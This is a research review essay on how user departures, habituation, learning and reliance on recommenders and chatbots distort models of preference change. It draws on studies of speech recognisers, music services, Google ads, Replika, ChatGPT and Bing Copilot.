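Speech recognisers make more errors on minority accents, and a person whom a recogniser keeps misunderstanding may give up on it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, asked what happens when developers then refit the recogniser to data from the people who stayed. Their model divides users into groups. In each round, a group keeps a fraction of its members, which is smaller the worse the predictions they receive, and gains a fixed number of newcomers:

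users next round = users now × fraction retained + newcomers

In the simplest version, the fraction retained is one minus the error rate. A group stops changing size once its departures equal its arrivals. If its error rate stays constant, this happens at

long-run size = newcomers per round / error rate

If two groups each get 1,000 newcomers per round, the group with a 5% error rate settles at 20,000 users and the group with a 25% error rate settles at 4,000. The first group then supplies five times as much data as the second. This is an example of selective retention, in which different kinds of user leave at different rates, so those who remain are not representative of those who joined.

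Refitting can widen the gap between groups, because a model that minimises average error gives more weight to the larger group. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification. In one of their simulations, two groups start with equal numbers and equally good predictions. One group becomes slightly smaller by chance, refitting then favours the larger group, and after 500 rounds the data contains almost nobody from the smaller one.

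An even simpler case shows how an equal start can be unstable. Half of the users want the number 1 and half want −1, but the model has to give everyone the same number. Its best choice is the average, 0, which leaves both groups equally dissatisfied. If the first group grows to 55% of users, the average becomes 0.10, and the squared error is 0.81 for the larger group and 1.21 for the smaller. Under the retention rule that Hashimoto and colleagues use, 44% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller would then stay. Even after equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the larger one has 55.5% of users, and the imbalance keeps growing in later rounds.

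One remedy is to train the model for the worst mix of users within some distance of the observed mix. This gives extra weight to people for whom the model makes large errors, without needing to know who belongs to which group. The method raised minority users' satisfaction in an autocomplete experiment with online workers. But it needs a lower limit on how small a group can become, since no training method can control the error on people who have almost vanished from the data.

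### A fixed model can appear to improve

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) treat the arrival and departure of users as natural selection among groups. They assume that each user belongs to one group and that each group's behaviour is fixed. A group's share of the population grows if the model is more accurate for that group than for others, perhaps because satisfied users invite their friends, and shrinks if the model is less accurate.

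Suppose a company fits a model once and never refits it. The company starts with two equally large groups of users, and the model is 90% accurate for group A and 80% accurate for group B. In each period, each group's share of users is multiplied by the model's accuracy for that group, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to one. After *t* periods, the ratio of A to B is (0.9/0.8)ᵗ.

| Periods | Group A's share | Average accuracy |
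|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 53% | 85.3% |
| 5 | 64% | 86.4% |
| 10 | 76% | 87.6% |
| 20 | 91% | 89.1% |

After ten periods the average has risen by 2.6 points, although the model is exactly the same and no user gets better predictions than before. The population has simply become easier to predict. Under this growth rule, the rise in each period has a simple formula:

rise in average accuracy = variance of accuracy between groups / average accuracy

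At the start this is 0.05² / 0.85 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 points. A variance can't be negative, so selection of this kind never lowers the average. Saig and Rosenfeld prove more generally that, with a fixed model, average accuracy ends up at least as high as it began, and in the limit only the best-served group remains.

This rise can hide staleness. Suppose users in both groups also change gradually, which lowers the model's accuracy for each group by 0.26 percentage points per period. After ten periods, accuracy is 87.4% for group A and 77.4% for group B, so everyone who stayed gets worse predictions than at the start. But the average is still about 85%, because the shift towards group A has offset the decline within each group, and an engineer who watched only the average would conclude that the model had not become less accurate.

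*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) also observes that overall accuracy can improve in Hashimoto and colleagues' model while accuracy for the minority falls, because the minority counts for less and less in the total. Refitting continues throughout in that model.

### What refitting changes

With a fixed model, the best-served group eventually becomes the largest, even if it starts out small. If group A began with 10% of users in the example above, it would overtake group B after 19 periods. If the model is refit, the outcome depends on which users are already present.

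Suppose the company can choose between the original model and a mirror image of it, which is 80% accurate for A and 90% for B. If *p* is A's share, the original has an average accuracy of 0.8 + 0.1*p*, and the mirror image has 0.9 − 0.1*p*. The company picks the model with the higher average, which is the one that is more accurate for the majority. If A started at 10%, it would now get the worse predictions and shrink further. The best available accuracy is 85% when the groups are equal and 90% when only one group remains, so it rises as the population moves away from an even split in either direction.

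Saig and Rosenfeld prove that this pattern holds whenever each refit finds the most accurate model of its type. A population with several groups can be in balance, but a small disturbance pushes it out of balance, and every stable outcome has only one group. Practical training methods can miss the most accurate model because they work from limited data and optimise a convenient substitute for accuracy. In some constructed cases, the resulting errors let two groups coexist stably.

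Their experiments on image recognition produced both outcomes. In one, the two groups were ordinary photographs and their mirror images. A network trained on an even mix scored 93.5%, but the mix was unstable, and once one group had taken over, accuracy for the remaining group fell to 92.6%. In another experiment, which used handwritten digits with some false labels, a mix of both groups was stable. Since the researchers simulated how the groups grew and shrank, these results don't show how fast real people leave.

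A company that knows the groups can counteract the drift. Saig and Rosenfeld show that if the target is 50% of users in each group, the company can make that unstable balance stable by training as if group A had 40% of users whenever it has 60%.

The prediction that whole groups will disappear depends on strong assumptions. In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, nobody joins for outside reasons. In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, newcomers keep a badly served group from vanishing completely. Saig and Rosenfeld also stress that their results describe the long-run limit and don't predict how soon it is reached. Selection can speed up if behaviour within the groups also changes. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves that, for certain such changes, the gap between two groups' retention rates is larger at every step than with fixed behaviour.

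### Departures from a music service

*Stay or Stray* combines a theory of this kind with records of real departures. Its recommender learns to sort visitors into mainstream and niche listeners. Each kind of listener visits more often when the recommender sorts its members correctly, and less often when it makes mistakes. The recommender adapts much faster than people change their visiting habits.

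The paper derives a threshold for the mainstream share of the population. Above it, the system moves towards a state in which niche listeners have stopped coming:

threshold = *v*ₙ*L* / (*v*ₘ*S* + *v*ₙ*L*)

Here *v*ₘ and *v*ₙ are the rates at which mainstream and niche listeners visit. The recommender describes each listener by a list of numbers. *S* measures how similar the average mainstream list is to the average niche list, and *L* is the same measure for the average niche list compared with itself. If both kinds visit equally often, the threshold is 80% when *S* is a quarter of *L* and 50% when *S* equals *L*. A smaller majority therefore drives niche listeners away when the two kinds are harder to tell apart. If *S* is negative for every combination of visiting rates, the recommender can separate the two kinds well enough to keep both.

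Niche listeners can leave even when they are not a minority. In the paper's standard simulation, the threshold was 35%, and they left when the two kinds of listener were equally numerous. The threshold also moves as visiting rates change. In one simulation with equal numbers, it started at 53% and visits from both kinds increased, but it then fell to 49% and niche listeners began to leave. A company that looked only at the early data would have seen both groups growing.

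The researchers analysed about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. They counted people as niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with less popular items, and as departed if they logged nothing for 30 days in a row. Close to half of the niche-heavy listeners departed, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular items. At those rates, if the two groups started out equal in size, about 60% of the remaining listeners would be people who mostly played popular items, not counting newcomers.

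This is good evidence that retention on a real service can be strongly selective, but weaker evidence about the cause. Niche listeners might leave because the recommender serves them badly, or because they use several services anyway. The researchers found that people who left had tended to click on items lower down the list, which fits with poor recommendations being the cause but doesn't establish it. They also fitted their model to the data and simulated what would follow. Niche listeners dropped away in the simulation, as the theory predicts, but this long-run outcome was not observed in the logs.

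### Why accuracy on current users is not enough

Higher average accuracy benefits the users who remain, but it is not a sign that users have stayed the same or that the model would work for the next users to arrive.

The company in the earlier example can detect the decline by weighting each group's accuracy by its original share. The weighted accuracy stays at 85% when only the mix changes, but falls to 82.4% after ten periods when users change as well. The company needs to know which group each user belongs to, and Hashimoto and colleagues point out that online services often lack such labels. The groups that matter here would be defined by how users respond to the system, which sign-up forms don't record.

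Reweighting can't correct for a group that has left entirely, because the data no longer include anyone from that group. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies several companies that compete for the same users. Each user sometimes goes to a habitual favourite and otherwise to whichever company predicts them best, and each company keeps updating its model on the users it gets. The researchers prove that when users follow habit at least half of the time, there are markets in which a company's model has no error on its regular users but an arbitrarily large error on the population as a whole, even though a model that works well for everyone exists. They call this the overspecialization trap. The company can't learn to serve other users because it never sees them, and it couldn't detect the problem from its own accuracy figures. Their solution is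 for the company to collect predictions from competitors' models, which contain information about the missing users.

A company can check an eight-week forecast of preference change only for users who are still there in week eight. Suppose a model's average error is 0.05 for the 60% who stay that long and would have been 0.20 for the 40% who leave. The measured error is 0.05, but the error for everyone who received a forecast would be 0.11. Comparisons between old and new users also miss people who left. Anthropic notes that its own comparison excludes people who signed up a year ago and have since left.

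### From predictive accuracy to preference change

All of these theories concern the accuracy of predictions that users experience directly. Users notice when a speech recogniser gets a word wrong, but they don't see a company's forecast of what they will want in two months, so an error in that forecast can't drive them away by itself. The theories apply to a preference dynamics model only if bad forecasts lead the system to choose content or answers that people dislike, or if people whose preferences are hard to forecast are also hard to serve for other reasons.

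The theories also assume that each group's behaviour is fixed. For preference dynamics, people's preferences can change as long as each group's transition law stays the same. A group would have to consist of people who respond to the system in the same way, whatever their age, country or taste in music.

Even then, it is unclear which users would leave. Those whose tastes adapt easily to what the system offers may be more satisfied and stay longer, but those who notice their tastes shifting may dislike it and quit. Suppose half of the users shift by 0.15 a week and half by 0.05, one kind stays at a rate of 90% per period and the other at 80%, and no newcomers arrive. The average shift starts at 0.10 a week, whichever kind stays at the higher rate.

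| Who stays longer | Average weekly shift after ten periods |
|---|---|
| People whose preferences shift easily | 0.126 |
| People whose preferences shift slowly | 0.074 |

A forecast of 0.10 would be too low in one case and too high in the other. A forecast that is too low is worse for a safeguard against manipulation, because the remaining users are easier to influence than the model predicts. The music service's departure rates can't show which case is more realistic, because they are broken down by what people listened to rather than by how much their tastes had changed.

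## How do habituation, learning and reliance change individual users?

Someone who uses a recommender or chatbot for months may tire of it, get better at using it or come to depend on it. They can then stop behaving as the fitted model predicts, even if nobody joins or leaves. Theories about arriving and departing users mostly leave out these changes because they treat each person's behaviour as fixed.

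### A simple law of preference change

One equation is enough to show where each process could act:

*u*′ = *u* + *b* (*x* − *u*)

Here *u* is the user's preference, *x* is the content's position on the same scale, and *b* is the user's sensitivity, a number between 0 and 1. Each exposure moves the preference a fraction *b* of the way towards the content. Suppose *u* is an interest in politics, the feed is entirely political (*x* = 1), and *b* is 0.10. A user who starts at 0.30 moves to 0.37 after one week and 0.433 after two.

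*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses this equation to represent mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The paper runs the equation only in simulations and does not fit it to real users. It cites an experiment that repeatedly showed people pictures of made-up products. Each extra viewing raised the products' ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the products were. Sensitivity to exposure can therefore depend on the situation as well as the person.

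In the example, the weekly shift falls from 0.070 to 0.063 even though *b* stays the same, because the user has less distance left to move. A weakening response to repeated content therefore does not by itself show that *b* has fallen. Checking whether it has requires dividing the shift by the remaining distance, which gives 0.10 in both weeks.

Tastes can also drift back once the novelty has gone. Curmei and colleagues represent this as a pull towards a personal baseline, *u*₀, and adding it to the equation gives

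*u*′ = *u* + *b* (*x* − *u*) + *c* (*u*₀ − *u*)

where *c* is the strength of the pull. Habituation could lower *b*, as people stop reacting to content they have seen many times. Reliance could raise *b*, if people defer more to a system they depend on, or it could lower *c*, so that shifts last longer. With a baseline of 0.30 and an entirely political feed, the invented numbers below show how much this would matter. The last column supposes that the user then stops using the feed, which leaves only the pull towards the baseline.

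| | *b* | *c* | Interest settles at | Weeks to lose half the shift after leaving the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was fitted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 7 |
| Habituation lowers *b* | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Reliance raises *b* | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 7 |
| Reliance lowers *c* | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 14 |

The two kinds of reliance lead to the same final level of interest, so a company couldn't distinguish them by that level alone. It would have to measure how fast people reached it, or how long the shift lasted in people who stopped using the feed.

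Learning to use the system would not change *b* or *c*, but it would change the choices that reveal *u*. A model based on the old link between preferences and choices would then estimate *u* incorrectly.

These are all hypotheses. Researchers have measured changes in clicks, wording, ratings and stated wishes, but none of the studies below estimated *b* or *c* for people's preferences.

### Ads blindness at Google

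The classic evidence on habituation comes from search advertising. People who see many poor ads become less inclined to click on any ad, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Good ads make people more inclined to click, which they call ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang) explains how Google measured both effects.

An ordinary test, which shows extra ads to one group and the usual number to another and then compares their clicks, mixes the immediate effect of the extra ads with their gradual effect on users' habits. The immediate effect changes with the season and with other updates to the site, and even small changes in it can hide the gradual one. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for this with statistical models.

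They changed the experiment instead. In one version, both groups see the same page after the test ends, so any remaining difference must come from what they saw earlier. The drawback is that the answer arrives only after the test, which can last several months. The cookie-cookie-day design gives an answer every day. It is named after cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser, and it works as follows:

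1. Google assigns one group of browsers to see the heavier ads for the whole experiment.
2. Every day, it also draws a new random group from a large pool of browsers that normally see the usual ads. This group sees the heavier ads for that day only.
3. Google compares the two groups' clicks on that day. Both are looking at the same kind of page, so the difference comes from what they saw on earlier days.

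Here is an invented example after 60 days.

| Group | Ads on earlier days | Ads today | Share of ads clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Usual | Usual | 3.4% |
| New group for the day | Usual | Heavier | 3.0% |
| Long-term group | Heavier | Heavier | 2.7% |

The drop from 3.4% to 3.0% is the immediate effect, and the drop from 3.0% to 2.7% comes from users changing. If a holiday cut all the click rates by a fifth, the long-term group would still click 10% less than the new group.

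*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) reports on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, each usually tested for about three months. In each case, users' willingness to click gradually approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten. Whether users became more or less willing to click depended on how relevant the ads had been and on the quality of the pages they led to. As a result of this research, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. It had also changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click.

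The exponential curves suggest that this habituation was fairly predictable. The equation with a fixed *b* produces an exponential curve because the distance to the final level shrinks by the same fraction at every step. Users' willingness to click changed, but the rule by which it changed seems to have stayed the same. A model that treated willingness to click as a fixed trait would have gone out of date over those months, but one that took account of the ads people had already seen might not have.

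This reassuring reading has limits, because the curves are averages over many users and individuals could have followed quite different paths. Google also had very few data points for predicting these effects, since each one took a study of several months. Changes to the page's design were much harder to model than changes to the ads.

The experiments measured behaviour. People may have learned that the ads on a page were seldom worth clicking while still wanting the same products. In that case the choice model changed, and a preference dynamics model that treated fewer clicks as a loss of interest in the products would be wrong.

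### A friendly chatbot loses some of its appeal

*Novelty and Primacy*, by Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (2021), distinguishes novelty, an interest in new technology that fades with time, from primacy, an engagement that grows. A randomised experiment with chatbots found signs of both at once.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the same language model, which they made by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. About 89% of participants completed the study.

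After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot as 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people rating the cold versions higher. A model fitted to first conversations would have kept predicting a gap of 11 points.

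Participants enjoyed talking to the warm chatbot less as the month went on, and their enjoyment ratings for the warm and cold versions converged. Boredom with the survey alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the small difference between the versions' helpfulness ratings stayed stable throughout.

These ratings are closer to a measure of preference change than Google's clicks are, because people reported directly how much they liked the conversations. They also show change within individuals, since the same people rated the same chatbot each day. But they don't show whether the chatbot's influence on people's other preferences also faded, because a person can enjoy a chatbot less and still be just as likely to take its advice.

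### Learning how to ask

New users of a chatbot don't know what it can do or how best to phrase a request. As they learn, their messages change even if their aims don't. They may change their messages without any plan, unlike the people in the music experiment who tried to steer an algorithm.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 139,535 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They looked at the first message of each session and separated the task from the wording around it. In "please help me write a cover letter", for example, the cover letter is the task and "please help me" is wording. They used a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers to measure how much a user's wording varied between sessions.

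Most users settled on a few ways of asking within about five sessions, but they kept bringing new tasks. The curves that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their 2,032 most persistent users imply the following averages:

| | After 5 sessions | After 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of task | 4 | 14 |
| Different ways of wording a request | 2 | 3 to 4 |

The narrowing disappeared when the researchers shuffled each user's sessions into a random order, so it reflects change over time. Each user settled on their own way of asking rather than converging on a single best one. Wording differed more between two experienced users than between one user's sessions.

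Users often reused wording from their early sessions. People who wrote "please" in at least one of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. For 13 common words and phrases, later use was between 5.7 and 49.4 times as frequent among people who had used them early. For an arbitrary letter of the alphabet, the ratio was only 2.2.

This link could exist even if the first few sessions don't create lasting habits, because polite people will say "please" both early and late, whatever happens in between. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this by including each user's personal tendency to use each word in their analysis, and the link remained strong. But each user has only one set of early sessions, so this method can't fully separate habits formed with the chatbot from habits people brought to it. Zhu and colleagues also say that their data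 can't establish causes.

One user in the log shows why learning is hard to distinguish from a change in preference. Over seven sessions, this person stopped writing "please" and began adding instructions such as "simple words only" to quite different tasks. The user may have developed a taste for short, plain answers, or may have always wanted them and just discovered that the chatbot would provide them if asked. In either case, a preference dynamics model would record a shift in *u* and might attribute it to the chatbot's earlier answers.

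Settled habits can also change when users switch to a new model. GPT-4 became available on the same site about six months after GPT-3.5, and 246 people had used both for more than three sessions. Their wording had become steady with GPT-3.5, but when they moved to GPT-4, it varied about as much as a typical newcomer's. A user simulator fitted to their last months with GPT-3.5 would have predicted too little variety, even though the people were the same and the website looked the same. These people chose to try the new model, so they may be more adventurous than average. Users who are moved to a new model without being asked could react differently.

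People who varied their wording more in their first few sessions kept using the site longer. A log of experienced users therefore overrepresents people who experimented early, which is another case of selective retention.

### Reliance in donated conversations

Website logs like these rarely follow one person for long. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who requested their data using their right under European data protection law and donated it to the researchers. The collection contains about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, and the average participant had been active for nearly two years. The researchers used GPT-4o to label each conversation's topic, ChatGPT's role in it and the personal information the user disclosed.

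Many of the trends look like growing reliance. Participants discussed a wider range of topics with ChatGPT, including more about health and mental health. The monthly share who treated it as a companion at least once rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025, and the monthly share who disclosed personal information rose from 60–70% to over 90%. Companionship was still a small part of most people's use, though it grew from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's exchanges.

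The most relevant trend for *b* is that people followed more of ChatGPT's suggestions. Before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in about 11% of conversations. Afterwards the share rose to almost 50%. People may have become easier to influence, but ChatGPT also began making more suggestions, which could produce the rise by itself.

Over the whole collection, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored one in 24.6%, so they accepted about 43% of the suggestions they received. Suppose this rate never changed. If a quarter of conversations contained one suggestion, about 11% of all conversations would include an accepted one. If three quarters contained two suggestions each, about 50% would, even though users were no more compliant. Finding out whether users became more compliant would require the acceptance rate per suggestion over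 time, preferably for suggestions of similar quality.

Karnam and colleagues found a similar pattern in human-like language. The share of ChatGPT's messages containing such language rose from 30% to around 60% after mid-2024, while the share of users' messages stayed between 20% and 30% throughout. They conclude that the system changed more than its users in this respect. GPT-4o also introduced new voice features, and people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of spoken exchanges, compared with 14% of others. Some of the apparent growth in attachment may therefore reflect the use of voice.

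Everyone in the sample had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which leaves out people who tried ChatGPT and gave up. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the question. The histories record only users' behaviour, so they don't show why it changed. Someone who starts asking about their health may have come to trust ChatGPT more, or may have wanted such a service all along and found the new version finally good enough.

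### Four weeks with a new companion

Researchers can ask users about attachment directly. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.ai, two AI companion services, then invited some of them to chat once a week with a plain chatbot built for the study. Of the 110 people who took part in the first week, 84 remained in the fourth. After each chat, participants answered questions about attachment and about signs of dependence, such as an urge to use the chatbot more and distress at the thought of losing it.

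The researchers compared these answers with the same people's earlier answers about their own companions. The table gives the gap in points on a seven-point scale, and a smaller gap means that the new chatbot came closer to the person's own companion.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Urge to use it more | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
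| Distress at losing it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Depth of personal disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

In Hwang and colleagues' study, scores changed less from beginning to end than the recovery after week 2 suggests. Only depth of disclosure clearly rose. Attachment in week 4 was about where it had been in week 1, and distress at losing the chatbot hardly changed. Hwang and colleagues emphasise the recovery, which they see as evidence that companionship can develop within a few conversations. The high first-week scores seem to reflect experience from outside the study, since participants' feelings about their own companions strongly predicted how they rated the new chatbot. They may have expected it to be like their own companions, been disappointed, and then adjusted.

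Selective retention could also produce a recovery, because less engaged participants were more likely to drop out, but it probably doesn't explain the whole recovery. Between weeks 2 and 4, the attachment gap closed by 0.55 points while the group shrank from 95 people to 84. For dropouts alone to cause that, the 11 who left would have had to score about four points below the average on a seven-point scale.

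If people transfer their feelings from one chatbot to another, a model fitted to someone's first week with a new assistant partly reflects their history with other products. But the study can't show how attachment begins in people who have never used an AI companion, because all its participants already used them and it had no comparison group.

### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues provide stronger evidence about reliance, because they assigned the chatbots at random. They also had some people talk about their emotions and personal lives and others about British political issues. They measured reliance by whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot and acted on its advice. People in emotional conversations scored 7 points higher on this measure in the first week and 10 points higher by the fourth.

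The warm chatbots also changed what people said they wanted. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future than people who had talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their initial answers. In a separate experiment with 1,506 people who had just one conversation, the researchers detected no such effect a month later. Of all the results here, the 6-point difference comes closest to showing that a chatbot changed a preference, but it measures only stated intent, and the researchers did not check whether people went on to use AI companions.

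So the same month of conversations made the warm chatbots less enjoyable and future companionship more appealing. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and the two can diverge, as they do in some addictions. The simple law has only one *u*, so it can't track both. It would forecast fading interest in a warm chatbot if engineers fitted it to people's ratings of each conversation, but growing interest if they fitted it to people's stated plans.

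Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that about 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, judging by how sad they felt when conversations ended. That figure means little by itself, because a quarter of people would show this pattern if each person's liking and wanting rose or fell at random. Comparing groups is more informative. The researchers estimate that one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who had a warm chatbot and emotional conversations instead of a cold chatbot and political ones.

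The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect that expected loss more than a steadily deepening bond. Over the same month, people felt less understood by the chatbot, and four weeks with a warm version brought no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health.

This evidence doesn't settle whether reliance raises *b*. The researchers measured interest in future companionship only at the start and the end, so the total change could have come from 20 equal steps or from steps that started small and grew as people became attached. Researchers could test this directly by giving people equally persuasive conversations on similar topics in the first and fourth weeks and comparing how far their views moved each time. Measuring again a month after taking the chatbot away would show whether the changes also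 lasted longer in the people who had relied on it most.

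## How can changed users be told apart from new ones?

A company that compares its long-standing users with new ones will usually find differences. The long-standing users may have changed since they joined, or they may have been different from the start, and usage records often fit both explanations equally well.

### Three dates that can't be separated

A person's behaviour on a given day can depend on how long they have used the product, when they joined and what the date is. Experience can change people, and people who join in different months can be different kinds of people. Everyone who uses the product on a given date also meets the same version of it, in the same season. But these three influences are tied together, because

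time since joining = current date − joining date

A user's joining date and the current date determine their length of experience, so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Researchers who study populations have the same problem with age, year of birth and the current year. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* explains that one can add a slope to each of the three trends so that the slopes cancel out and the data stay the same.

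Imagine that a company measures how far a standard week of content shifts its users' preferences, and gets these averages:

| | In January | In February | In March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in January | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Joined in February | | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Joined in March | | | 0.12 |

At least three explanations fit every number in the table.

| Explanation | Each month of experience adds | Each month's delay in joining adds | Each calendar month adds |
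|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and product updates both make people easier to influence | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Only the updates do, and later joiners are harder to influence | 0 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Only experience does, and later joiners are easier to influence | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the company stopped updating the product, the figure for the January joiners would rise by 0.01 a month, stay at 0.14 or rise by 0.02 a month, depending on which explanation is correct. A larger sample would not show which one is correct, because it would only measure the same six averages more precisely. Following a single group of joiners doesn't help either. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018) notes that within one group, experience and calendar time increase together.

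Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, studied surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, where being interviewed can change later answers. If new people join in every period and the survey follows them for long enough, only the straight-line part of the effect of experience is lost, and any bend in it can be recovered. Suppose experience adds 0.04 in the first month and 0.01 in the second. The data would show that the second effect is 0.03 smaller than the first, but they would fit 0.01 and −0.02 equally well. The company would know that the effect was slowing down, but not whether it had levelled off or reversed.

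Extra assumptions can help separate the effect of experience from differences between groups of joiners. One is that experience stops mattering after a certain time. Another is that successive groups differ only by a limited amount. In the table above, if each month's delay in joining changes the figure by at most 0.005 in either direction, each month of experience must add between 0.005 and 0.015. Okubo also considers checking that successive groups match on traits that taking part can't change. For a chatbot, these might include age or birthplace, but two groups can match on both and still respond to it differently.

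Breaks in participation are another source of information. The US Current Population Survey interviews a household for four months, stops for eight, then interviews it for four more. Okubo shows that this schedule can distinguish an effect that grows with each interview from one that grows with each month. Chatbot users also take breaks, which could in principle separate the effect of conversations from the effect of time. But the survey schedules its breaks in advance, while chatbot users decide when to take theirs and may do so because they have lost interest.

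### How departures can look like learning

Okubo's results assume that nobody drops out. Departures can also produce a learning curve, because the average success rate rises when less successful users leave sooner, even if nobody learns anything. In one invented service, half of the newcomers succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, and these rates never change. Each month, 90% of the more successful group stay, and 75% of the less successful group do.

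| Months since joining | Share of the original group still there | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 58% | 72.7% |
| 6 | 35% | 75.0% |
| 12 | 16% | 78.0% |

Survivorship bias is the error of treating the people who remain as typical of everyone who started. Comparing each person with their own earlier record removes the false improvement, since every individual difference in this example is zero, but it can't provide later data on the people who left. About 90% of those who remain after a year are of the more successful kind, so their records would show little about how the others would have developed.

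Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, studied the posts of about 16 million Reddit users from 2007 to 2014. The longer users had been on the site, the more they posted each month on average, because the less active users had left. When the researchers grouped users by how long they eventually stayed, they found that those who left early had posted less from the start, and those who stayed for years posted at a steady or slowly falling rate.

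On Reddit, the arrival of new users hid a change among existing ones. Between 2010 and 2014, the average comment became 9% shorter, but average length rose by 10% to 15% in every group of users who had joined by 2010. The overall average fell because later users wrote shorter comments and far outnumbered the earlier ones. Departures can't explain the rise within the groups, because people who wrote long comments were more likely to leave. It is unclear whether people learned to write more or whether something about Reddit encouraged everyone to do so.

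### Six months of Bing Copilot

The most direct evidence on chatbots comes from Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The records didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers excluded people who had used the service in the previous three months and treated the rest as new. They sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have included few heavy users. A separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day showed how use was changing overall.

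The researchers divided each person's active days into four quarters and compared the first with the last. Sentence length, their measure of message complexity, rose by 6% to 10%, and task completion by 0% to 2%. The corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Some trends ran in opposite directions. For example, messages per conversation rose by about half in the population but fell among people active on 11 to 25 days.

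The population's aims also changed. Simple factual questions fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write or edit text nearly doubled, from 6% to 12%. Individual users showed few consistent changes of this kind, but they pursued 10% to 30% fewer different aims and subjects in the last quarter of their active days than in the first.

Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that new arrivals caused the trends in the population. To check this, they took people who were active on only one to four days, and so had little time to change, and grouped them by when they first appeared. Later arrivals differed from earlier ones in the same way that the population had changed over time. Heavy users also already differed from light users in their earliest conversations, so most of that difference can't have come from practice.

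The problem of the three dates still applies, because later arrivals also met a later version of Copilot. Two sums show what the data can establish:

change within a user = effect of experience + effect of the date

change between successive newcomers = effect of joining later + effect of the date

For sentence length, the first change was roughly 8% and the second roughly 24%. If the date had no effect, experience added 8% and joining later added 24%. If instead product updates lengthened everyone's sentences by 24%, experience must have shortened them by 16%. This second explanation requires two large effects that nearly cancel out on several measures at once, so Hicke and Tomlinson's conclusion is more plausible. An update that affected only newcomers, such as a different welcome page, is harder to rule out.

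*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a platform where people practise skills. Among 1,712 people who used it both before and after ChatGPT's release, practice habits did not shift towards the style associated with AI. People who joined after AI became widely available arrived with different habits. However, anyone who took up AI and left the platform would be missing from the first group, which could explain part of its stability.

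This evidence suggests that changes in average behaviour often come from composition drift, which reweighting can partly correct in a preference dynamics model. But Hicke and Tomlinson's measures are coarse. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each task had been completed, and its labels agreed only weakly with those of two human annotators, who often disagreed with each other. Averages can also hide opposite changes. If half of the users became 20% easier to influence and the other half 20% harder, the average would barely move, but the forecast for every individual would be wrong.

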